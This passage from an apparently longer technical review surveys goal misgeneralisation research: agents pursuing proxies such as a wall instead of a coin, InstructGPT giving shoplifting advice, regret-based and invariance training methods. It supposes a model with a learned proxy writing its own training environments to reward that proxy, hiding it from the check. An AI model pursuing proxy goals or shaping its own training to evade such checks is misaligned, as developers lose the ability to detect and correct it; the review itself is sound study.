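Let $V$ be 4 and let all weights start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, "red" already supplies half of the target, so "red" rises to 3 and "ring" only to 1. The agent now values a red ring at 4 and a red cross at 5, and would tend to choose the cross over the ring it had just been trained to fetch. If the second goal had been a black ring, "ring" would have reached 2.

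The full model lets some features gain weight faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. With one set of 57 fitted numbers, it described the choices of 298 agents well, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of those with two. The order of the stages had a real but fairly small effect, since a version that ignored it did almost as well. Brown and Young used one type of network and one seed per agent, which is a significant limitation given how much difference seeds made in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

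### From small agents to larger systems

The moved coin is still the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how AI systems can become misaligned. The example proves that training with a correct reward and a great deal of variety can produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. It is little evidence of how often this happens, because the coin, cheese and keys experiments were designed to go wrong, as were many of the examples from Shah and colleagues, by their own account.

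Small agents also start with random weights and learn only from their game. A language model already has some concept of a coin, which might make the intended objective easier to learn, or might just make more proxies available. Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, about 80,000 times as many as the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied. They prompted it with ten worked examples of sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. Gopher coped well with one unknown or three, but when there were none, it asked needless questions, such as what the value of 6 was, before answering. The examples all fitted the rule "ask at least one question first", and one example without unknowns would have contradicted it. The habit was fairly harmless and came from prompting rather than training, but the model's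 size alone did not resolve the ambiguity.

Their other example from language models is less clear. InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It might have learned to be informative whatever the question, because few of its training questions were harmful. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the training itself may have rewarded such advice.

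The exact proxies are unlikely to carry over to frontier models, since changing the seed or line colour was enough to alter them in a maze. Developers also can't train a thousand copies of a frontier model to see which outcomes are typical. The difficulty of knowing what to vary probably does carry over. Langosco and colleagues knew that the cheese's position had to vary because they had fixed it in the corner themselves. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange someone's social life before a pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it, because booking a restaurant had always matched what the person wanted. Its developers could have varied the restaurants, guests and times without thinking to vary whether it was safe to meet.

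## How rare can the deciding situations be, and can training find them?

Even if the developers of Shah and colleagues' imagined social assistant had included a few pandemics in its training, it might still have booked restaurants during the next one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when such situations can be too rare in training to correct a proxy. They then tested whether a training method can find these situations and increase how often they appear in training, without the proxy being specified in advance.

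### When a small share is too small

They describe a change of conditions by the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\alpha$, and in deployment, $\beta$. The risk is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. Scores in each level run from 0 to 1, and as before, pursuing the proxy in a distinguishing level can lower the score on the intended objective by more than $C$.

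Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Real training runs stop a little short of the maximum, so suppose that training may return any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The first theorem covers the case where

$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

Training may then return a policy that, in deployment, is ideal for the proxy but averages more than $\beta C$ below the best possible on the intended objective.

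For example, suppose that 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing and that $\varepsilon$ is 1%. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can be perfect in the other 99.5% of levels. Even if it scores 0 in every distinguishing level, it loses at most 0.005 on average, which is half of the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.8, the same agent can lose more than 0.8 there.

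The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. A share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels slightly above $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee safety either. An agent that loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level loses more than $\alpha C$ on average, so with the same $C$ and $\varepsilon$, training rules it out once $\alpha$ reaches 1.25%. An agent that fails in only some of those levels could still pass training.

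Longer training should help, because it brings the policy closer to the best average. In one of the researchers' games, with an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of $\alpha$, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps with most of the methods that search for high regret.

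### Training on the worst case

Those methods aim for a different target, called *minimax expected regret*:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\,G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here $G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ on the intended objective $R$, averaged over a mix of levels $\Lambda$. One can think of training as a game in which an adversary chooses the mix of levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on that mix. The adversary can concentrate on a single type of level, however rare it was originally, and needs no information about the proxy to do so. In the example above, the proxy-seeking agent's regret is at most 0.005 on the original mix but more than 0.8 on the adversary's. Training then corrects the agent in those levels, and the adversary switches to the levels where the agent now does worst.

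An adversary that looked for low scores would work less well than one that looked for high regret, because the lowest scores come from impossible levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a score-based adversary in a maze game where walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. Regret avoids this problem because no policy could do better in an impossible level, so the agent's regret there is 0.

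The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. The researchers also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on every possible mix must be within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret.

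This guarantee is much stronger than the first theorem allows for ordinary training, but it requires an adversary that can produce every level deployment might contain, and a reward that is correct in all of them. Training must also get close to the lowest worst-case regret, which neural networks don't reliably do. If the adversary finds only nearly the worst mix of levels, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall.

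The agent must also be able to tell which level it is in. If two levels look the same but call for opposite actions, every policy has some regret in at least one of them. The agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret in other levels below this unavoidable amount, so it could go on pursuing a proxy wherever doing so causes less regret than that.

### Searching mazes for high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games on a 13 × 13 grid. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of Keys and Chests in which most levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested agents on distinguishing levels.

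The thresholds given earlier for these games apply when levels are sampled at random from a fixed mix. The dish game had the lowest threshold, at about 1% distinguishing levels. Below each game's threshold, agents still did well in ordinary levels but skilfully pursued the proxy in distinguishing ones.

These thresholds depend on how prominent the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, and the researchers had marked the dish in six grids but the cheese in only one. When they marked the dish in only one grid too, even agents trained with random sampling resisted the proxy fairly well at very small shares of distinguishing situations. The number of such situations a model needs depends on its inductive bias, so there is probably no general answer.

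The researchers compared random sampling with two methods that search for levels with high regret. Prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It draws new levels from the original mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains the agent only on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes copies of stored levels with 12 small random changes each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese out of the corner or off the dish, so ACCEL could copy distinguishing levels but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

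Both methods usually trained agents on far more distinguishing levels than the original mix contained. In the corner game, every version of both methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so with even fewer. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it exact regret values. It then did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

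When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, there was nothing to copy. The researchers then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, and with exact regret values ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralisation. Training can therefore find a distinguishing situation that nobody put in the data, provided that its tools can vary the right feature, which the researchers knew in this case.

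The search roughly doubled the computing time, since the agent had to play extra levels to estimate its regret. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, some of the agents trained by these methods still failed at certain positions.

### When regret is hard to estimate

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible score. A shortest-path algorithm can find it in a small maze, but a designer who already knew the best policy for a real task would have little reason to train one. The more realistic versions of both methods estimated regret as the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average.

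This estimate failed in Keys and Chests. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 2.9, and an agent that wastes time collecting spare keys has always scored 2.6. Its true regret is 0.3, but the estimate is 0, so the adversary discards a level that could have corrected the agent. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely ever to reach a high score there by chance. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling. ACCEL's ability to multiply levels seems to have made the error worse, since prioritised replay was less affected.

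*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the same difficulty in more complex games, where regret can't be computed exactly. It instead chooses levels by *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the agent succeeds, so the score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. This is a sensible way to teach skills, but it could miss a wrong goal. If an agent always runs past a moved coin, $p$ is 0 and the level gets the lowest possible score, even though the agent's regret is greatest there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how learnability methods affect goal misgeneralisation.

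Researchers have since applied regret-based training to language models. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one model act as both designer and agent. The designer wrote small interactive environments as computer programs, each with a hint, and the agent attempted each environment with and without the hint. The designer's reward was the gap between the agent's two scores, an estimate of regret. Impossible environments produce no gap because the hint doesn't help, and easy ones produce none because the agent doesn't need it. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning was 5.3 points higher than with the best method that used a fixed set of environments.

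These are gains in competence. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model's objective generalised to new conditions, and their method might not ensure that it does. The designer writes each environment and its reward, and it shares all its weights with the agent. If the model had learned a proxy, it could write environments that rewarded the proxy, and the gap between its two scores would not reveal the problem. In a related approach, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacking model to find prompts that make a defending model misbehave. This made the defender more helpful and harder to attack.

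### Situations that nobody can build or label

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in distinguishing situations once they have found them, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both assumptions are easy to meet in a maze, where a program can put the cheese on any free square and the reward for reaching it never changes. Both may fail for the engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example, who cannot label code whose faults are too subtle to notice. If every situation that training can reach is ambiguous in this way, a policy that pursues the proxy has zero regret in all of them, so the adversary cannot find a situation that exposes it.

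A wrong reward may be worse than a missing one. The adversary selects levels where the agent's regret is largest, meaning its score falls furthest below what some policy could get under the reward as written. If an error in the reward gives a huge score for a harmful action, a well-behaved agent has high regret in the levels where that action is available. The adversary would then concentrate on those levels, and the agent would learn to take the action, whereas ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels might rarely have included them.

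One response is to keep several candidate objectives for as long as the data fit them all. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed such a method for classifying images and text. Suppose every labelled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The method trains a network with two or more output "heads" that share most of their processing. Each head must classify the labelled photographs correctly, and the heads' answers must be as statistically independent as possible on a second, unlabelled set that includes cows on sand and camels on grass.

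The measure of dependence between two heads' answers $a$ and $b$ is their mutual information:

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If the unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations equally often, two heads that both rely on the animal always agree, and $I$ is 1 bit. If one relies on the animal and the other on the background, they agree half the time and $I$ is 0. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could give the opposite of the other's answer while relying on the same feature, and $I$ would still be 1 bit.

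A person then labels the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In principle, one photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose between a head that uses the animal and one that uses the background. In tests where the misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, the method did better with 4 labels from the new conditions than two kinds of fine-tuning did with 128. It still needs unlabelled examples in which the intended and misleading features predict different labels, and one of its heads must have learned the intended feature.

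Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to goals by having a person choose between two candidate rewards for their CoinRun agent. The person only had to compare two pictures, one showing success under each reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent without this help, to maximise the average of the two rewards. It got the coin in 65.42% of levels, more than the standard agent but fewer than the one with a person's help. Averaging is a reasonable compromise when an agent can do fairly well by both rewards. It is less useful when they conflict, as when a model must either report a fault in some code or predict that the engineer will miss it.

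### Asking for help

An agent could also keep its single objective and hand over control when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. A mentor, which was a second agent trained with coins in random places, chose the next move whenever the first agent was too uncertain about its own choice.

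Asking for help got the agent more coins, but it usually asked too late. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, and asked most often when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level hadn't ended. The researchers then had an anomaly detector decide when the agent should ask, using either the game's images or the agent's internal processing of them. This worked better, but no better than asking at random moments. Random requests at least brought in the mentor before the agent had passed the coin.

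To find out what was going wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask for help. The controller given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal processing asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. The researchers conclude that the agent's network probably did not represent the coin. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues examined did track its cheese, and it had been trained with the cheese in slightly varied positions. Some variety in training may therefore be necessary before an agent can detect that its goal is in doubt, though the two agents played different games.

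*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives theoretical results on how much help an agent needs when mistakes can't be undone. The agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its overall score is the product of these chances, so small risks compound quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

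They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help forever or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can come to perform as well as the mentor while the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. Its algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

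That guarantee assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, so it depends on how the agent measures similarity. The CoinRun agent had no good way to recognise that a moved coin mattered. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a set of test environments for this problem, in which an agent must learn when to hand control to an expert it did not meet during training.

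## Can a learner find what stays constant across several labelled distributions?

An agent may be able to learn that a moved coin matters if it knows where each training example came from. Researchers call labelled sources of data, such as the two game studios imagined earlier, *environments*. They have designed training methods that look for relations that hold in every environment, such as the link between reaching the coin and getting the reward, which held for both studios. These methods work on small problems whose environments differ in the right way. On most realistic image datasets, ordinary training on the pooled data from all environments has done about as well.

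### Why causes predict steadily

Developers usually pool and shuffle their data before training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue that this throws away useful information. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Shuffling the photographs together hides that difference.

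The idea comes from research on cause and effect. A target depends on its direct causes in the same way whatever happens to other variables, provided that nothing interferes with the target itself. Other predictors can fail when conditions change. For example, a barometer predicts rain quite well, but not inside a pressure chamber.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this into a method called *invariant causal prediction*. The method tests every subset of the available features to see whether the target's relation to those features, including the spread of the remaining errors, is the same in every environment. It returns only the features that appear in every subset that passes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, one gene's activity varied more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without. Taking a second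 gene's activity into account removed any significant difference, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

With a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%, every feature the method returns is a true direct cause. The user doesn't have to know what changed between the environments, but if nothing changed, the empty subset passes and the method returns no causes. The guarantee requires that none of the changes acted directly on the target and, in the main version, that no hidden variable influences it. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give about a million. The method doesn't work on photographs, because no individual pixel makes an animal a cow.

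### A river and its gauge

A version of an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows where ordinary training goes wrong. Let $X_1$ be rainfall, $Y$ the level of a river and $X_2$ the reading of a gauge, each measured as a difference from its average:

$$X_1=\text{noise of variance } s,\qquad Y=X_1+\text{noise of variance } s,\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise of variance } 1$$

A learner has to predict the level from the rainfall and the gauge. Its two environments are a calm region with $s=1$ and a stormy one with $s=9$. For a given $s$, the weighted sum with the lowest average squared error is

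$$\hat Y=\frac{1}{1+s}\,X_1+\frac{s}{1+s}\,X_2$$

The weights are (0.5, 0.5) in the calm region and (0.1, 0.9) in the stormy one, where the gauge's own noise matters less. A learner that used rainfall alone would find that the best weight was 1 in both regions, and the methods look for this kind of constancy.

Ordinary training on an equal mixture of the two regions gives weights of about (0.17, 0.83). Suppose the gauges in a new region measure the distance from a bridge down to the water, so that $X_2$ becomes $-Y$ plus noise. The table shows the average squared error of four rules before and after this reversal.

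| Rule | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Calm | Stormy | Calm, gauge reversed | Stormy, gauge reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on pooled data | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 6.8 | 55.9 |
| Best for the worse region | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 7.7 | 62.5 |
| Rainfall alone | 1, 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Always predict the average | 0, 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 |

In training, the pooled rule beats rainfall alone, by a factor of almost ten in the stormy region. After the reversal, it does much worse than always predicting the average. Minimising the error in the worse of the two regions makes the learner rely on the gauge even more, because the stormy region has the larger error and the gauge is more useful there. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this worst-case training generally amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. It therefore does not penalise the use of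 a feature that helps in all of them.

Invariant causal prediction would also fail here. The errors left after predicting from rainfall have a variance of 1 in one region and 9 in the other, so the method would reject rainfall even though it is the true cause.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, allows the size of the errors to vary and requires only that the same rule be the best one in every environment. It splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor $w$:

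$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^{e}$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

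In this version $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The penalty measures how quickly the error would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The pooled rule for the river has a penalty because the best multiplier for it is 0.77 in the calm region and 1.03 in the stormy one. For rainfall alone, the best multiplier is 1 in both. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.4, rainfall alone has the lower total of error and weighted penalty. Rainfall alone and always predicting the average are the only weighted sums with no penalty.

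The researchers' main test, Colored MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits. A network has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

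Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw the digits in grey. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and this difference was enough for IRM to reduce the network's reliance on colour, even though colour was the better predictor in both. If this worked in general, designers could correct a network's reliance on a proxy without building an environment in which the proxy usually failed.

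### Training for the worst-off group

Designers who already suspect a particular proxy can divide the training data into groups and minimise the error of whichever group does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss. Like minimax regret, this directs training towards the cases that the model handles worst, but a person has to define the groups in advance. In the researchers' Waterbirds dataset, which pastes pictures of birds onto new backgrounds, the four groups are waterbirds and landbirds on water and on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

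Waterbirds on land are distinguishing situations, since the bird and the background point to different labels. Worst-case training can make the 56 such training images in Waterbirds count for as much as thousands of others. It could not correct the rule in the river example because neither of the two environments contained reversed gauges.

The researchers also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. In MultiNLI, sentence pairs containing words like "never" are usually contradictions. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

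| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-robust | Ordinary, stopped early | Group-robust, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group-robust training did little on two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones. Its training error is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group-robust training almost nothing to correct. Stopping early prevented this, as did penalising large weights in the two image tasks, so training had to trade error in one group against error in another. Average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

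These results fit the hypothesis that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that covers most examples, then memorise the exceptions. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) uses this hypothesis to explain many failures of machine learning. If the hypothesis is right, a network that meets a few distinguishing situations in training may memorise them one by one and leave its general rule unchanged. It could then score perfectly on the training cases that developers added to correct a proxy, while still following the proxy elsewhere.

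Group-robust training also depends on someone knowing that the background matters. Without that knowledge, designers can try to spread their data evenly. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* shows that training on a uniform distribution over a known domain gives the best worst-case performance across all sufficiently diverse test distributions. Designers must still decide what the domain includes. If it includes rivers with reversed gauges, a dataset without any is not uniform over that domain.

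### How many environments are enough?

Rainfall was easy to identify because the gauge was the only unstable feature. With two unstable features, their sum can look stable even though neither is. For example, a photograph's greenness and brightness might both be higher on average for cows than for camels, by 2 and 1 respectively in one country and by 1 and 2 in another. Their sum would be 3 higher for cows in both countries, so it would look stable. In a third country both differences might be −1, and the sum would then be misleading because it would be higher for camels.

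Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. In a linear model with $d_e$ unstable features and $E$ environments, IRM's best solution ignores all the unstable features if and only if

$$E>d_e$$

With fewer environments, the best solution uses unstable features and has a lower training error than the rule the designers want. A third country with differences of 1 and 1 would rule out the sum of greenness and brightness. But photographs can have a huge number of unstable features, and few datasets come from more than a handful of labelled sources.

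More environments may not be enough for non-linear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that follows the intended rule on almost all the training data but uses the rule that ordinary training would learn almost everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, so IRM would score it almost the same as the model the designers want, yet its accuracy can fall almost to zero when the unstable features' relationship with the label reverses. Only environments that roughly cover the range of possible conditions would rule it out, and ordinary training should then do well too. Like the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the proof shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not how often training would find it.

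Another fault of the practical penalty is that it checks only whether scaling the output would help. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. With the original percentages, the penalty led to the right rule. They then considered a case where shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagreed 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. When colour disagreed 90% of the time in testing, the full version of IRM had a loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28 and the practical version 0.38. All three rules still gave the same yes-or-no answers, so the harm was misplaced confidence. Neither unlimited data nor unlimited environments of this type would have removed it.

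### The DomainBed comparison

Most of these objections are theoretical. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the most influential practical test. The study used its own software, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, with the same networks and equal tuning for each method. It trained 45,900 networks in total and always tested them on an environment absent from training.

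Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group-robust training with the environments as groups. The best method scored 67.2%. Ordinary training also beat the published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared them. They attribute this mostly to larger networks, careful tuning and *data augmentation*, which adds irrelevant variation by randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images.

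Even on Colored MNIST, all nine methods scored about 52%, averaged over tests that each held out a different environment. This is probably because the researchers chose settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, where a network that uses colour scores higher than one that ignores it. When they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could find the stable feature, but only with information about the test environment, which it was supposed to handle unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own procedure for choosing settings is incomplete.

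It is less clear how much the comparison shows about proxies. In every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments change what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. For example, a network might train on photographs and then have to classify cartoons. In *OoD-Bench*'s terms, these are mostly diversity shifts, while a moved coin is a correlation shift. The results are good evidence that labelling the sources of varied data does little to help a network classify unfamiliar-looking images, but weaker evidence about choosing between two features that always went together. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves question whether some of the datasets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons.

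### Replies and the current position

One reply is that the penalties did harm by making networks fit the training data less well. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible without raising the training error. This may suit the DomainBed datasets, but it fails in the river example. Rainfall alone has a higher training error than the pooled rule, so a method that allows no extra error will keep using the gauge.

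Another reply blames the environments. A proxy can look stable simply because no environment changed it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity by a number $\gamma$, which is larger when the unstable features differ more between environments. In one linear setting with $d$ dimensions, $k$ of them stable, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

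$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^{2}}$$

Multiplying by $E$ gives the total amount of data needed, which does not depend on the number of environments. Doubling the environments' diversity cuts this total to a quarter, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. But the result requires the environments to differ in every unstable direction. Differences among $E$ environments can span at most $E-1$ directions, so the condition Rosenfeld and colleagues found still applies.

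Zhou and colleagues also show that finding the stable feature may be impractical even when the environments are diverse enough. They construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a reasonable amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could, assuming a related search problem is hard. These are worst cases, and ordinary photographs may well be easier.

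By 2026, the methods that had made the most progress against proxies used extra information. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most of the methods it compared still generalised poorly when misleading correlations were strong, and that some did worse than ordinary training. Its own method, which uses a small number of unlabelled images from the new conditions, beat ordinary training by 38.9 percentage points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) has the designers draw a diagram showing which processes may change, such as the one that colours a digit. Its method then searches for the classifier with the best worst-case performance under those assumptions.

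Language models pose an additional problem because their training text doesn't come divided into useful environments. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) therefore builds its own from sets of reasoning problems that share the same logic. Lopez-Paz, who helped develop both IRM and DomainBed, still defends the basic idea in a November 2026 essay. He argues that a claim's stability across relevant changes is a better sign of truth than its probability under the training data, because a falsehood repeated a million times becomes probable. The essay only sketches how to test this with language models. The principle has held up better than the algorithms, and designers still have to decide which changes are relevant.

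### What a robust agent has to know

All these methods try to make a learner rely on causes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes well with many changes must have learned causes, however its developers trained it.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A shift changes one or more variables, for example by fixing a value, either always or with some probability. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't practise under the new conditions. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every such shift, one can work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility from the agent's decisions alone. The error in the model's probabilities is at most an amount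 that is zero when $\delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small.

The proof looks for the shifts at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, which costs 1, when getting wet costs 4. Carrying it is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 25%. An experimenter tells the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If $p$ is the natural chance of rain, an ideal agent switches to carrying the umbrella when

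$$q+(1-q)\,p=0.25$$

If the switch comes at $q=1/16$, then $p$ must be 0.2. The experimenter can then force the barometer to read "storm" and repeat the test. If the agent's switching point stays the same, it is treating the barometer as having no effect on rain. An agent that had learned only that storm readings go with rain would start carrying the umbrella needlessly, which would increase its regret.

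The theorem establishes that a collection of correlations cannot support low regret under all these shifts, so training on many distributions should favour agents that learn causes, if the data allow it. It doesn't show that varied training will produce an agent this robust. If the training data leave the causal structure undetermined, no training method can guarantee such robustness. The required range of shifts is very wide, covering every variable that affects the utility. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have learned a less complete model. Their proof excludes decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, as moves in a game do, but *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to such cases.

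### Knowledge that serves any goal

Knowing the causes does not determine how an agent will use that knowledge. An agent with a perfect model of CoinRun, for example, could use it to get the coin or to reach the wall. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given and keep it the same under every shift. They also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any utility function that depends on the same variables. They suggest that this result could explain how training on a narrow objective leads to general competence.

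An agent with low regret on the intended objective under every shift, including shifts that move the coin, would in effect be pursuing the coin. But the theorem assumes low regret on a particular objective and derives the agent's knowledge from that assumption. Finding out whether the assumption holds for the coin or for the wall still requires testing the agent in levels where the coin is not at the wall.

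Invariance methods have a similar limitation, since they select whatever most steadily predicts the labels or rewards they are given. In Friedl and colleagues' example, an engineer labels code, and the code's correctness affects each label only through the engineer's judgement. If the designers add environments with different programming languages, some of which the engineer knows better than others, the link between correctness and the labels will vary, while the link between the engineer's judgement and the labels stays perfect. A method that worked as intended would therefore select the engineer's judgement, which is only a proxy for correctness. Using a different engineer in each environment could help, because no single engineer's judgement would then predict all the labels. But if all the engineers missed the same kind of fault, comparing their labels would not reveal it.

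## Does wider training data make large models more competent in unfamiliar conditions?

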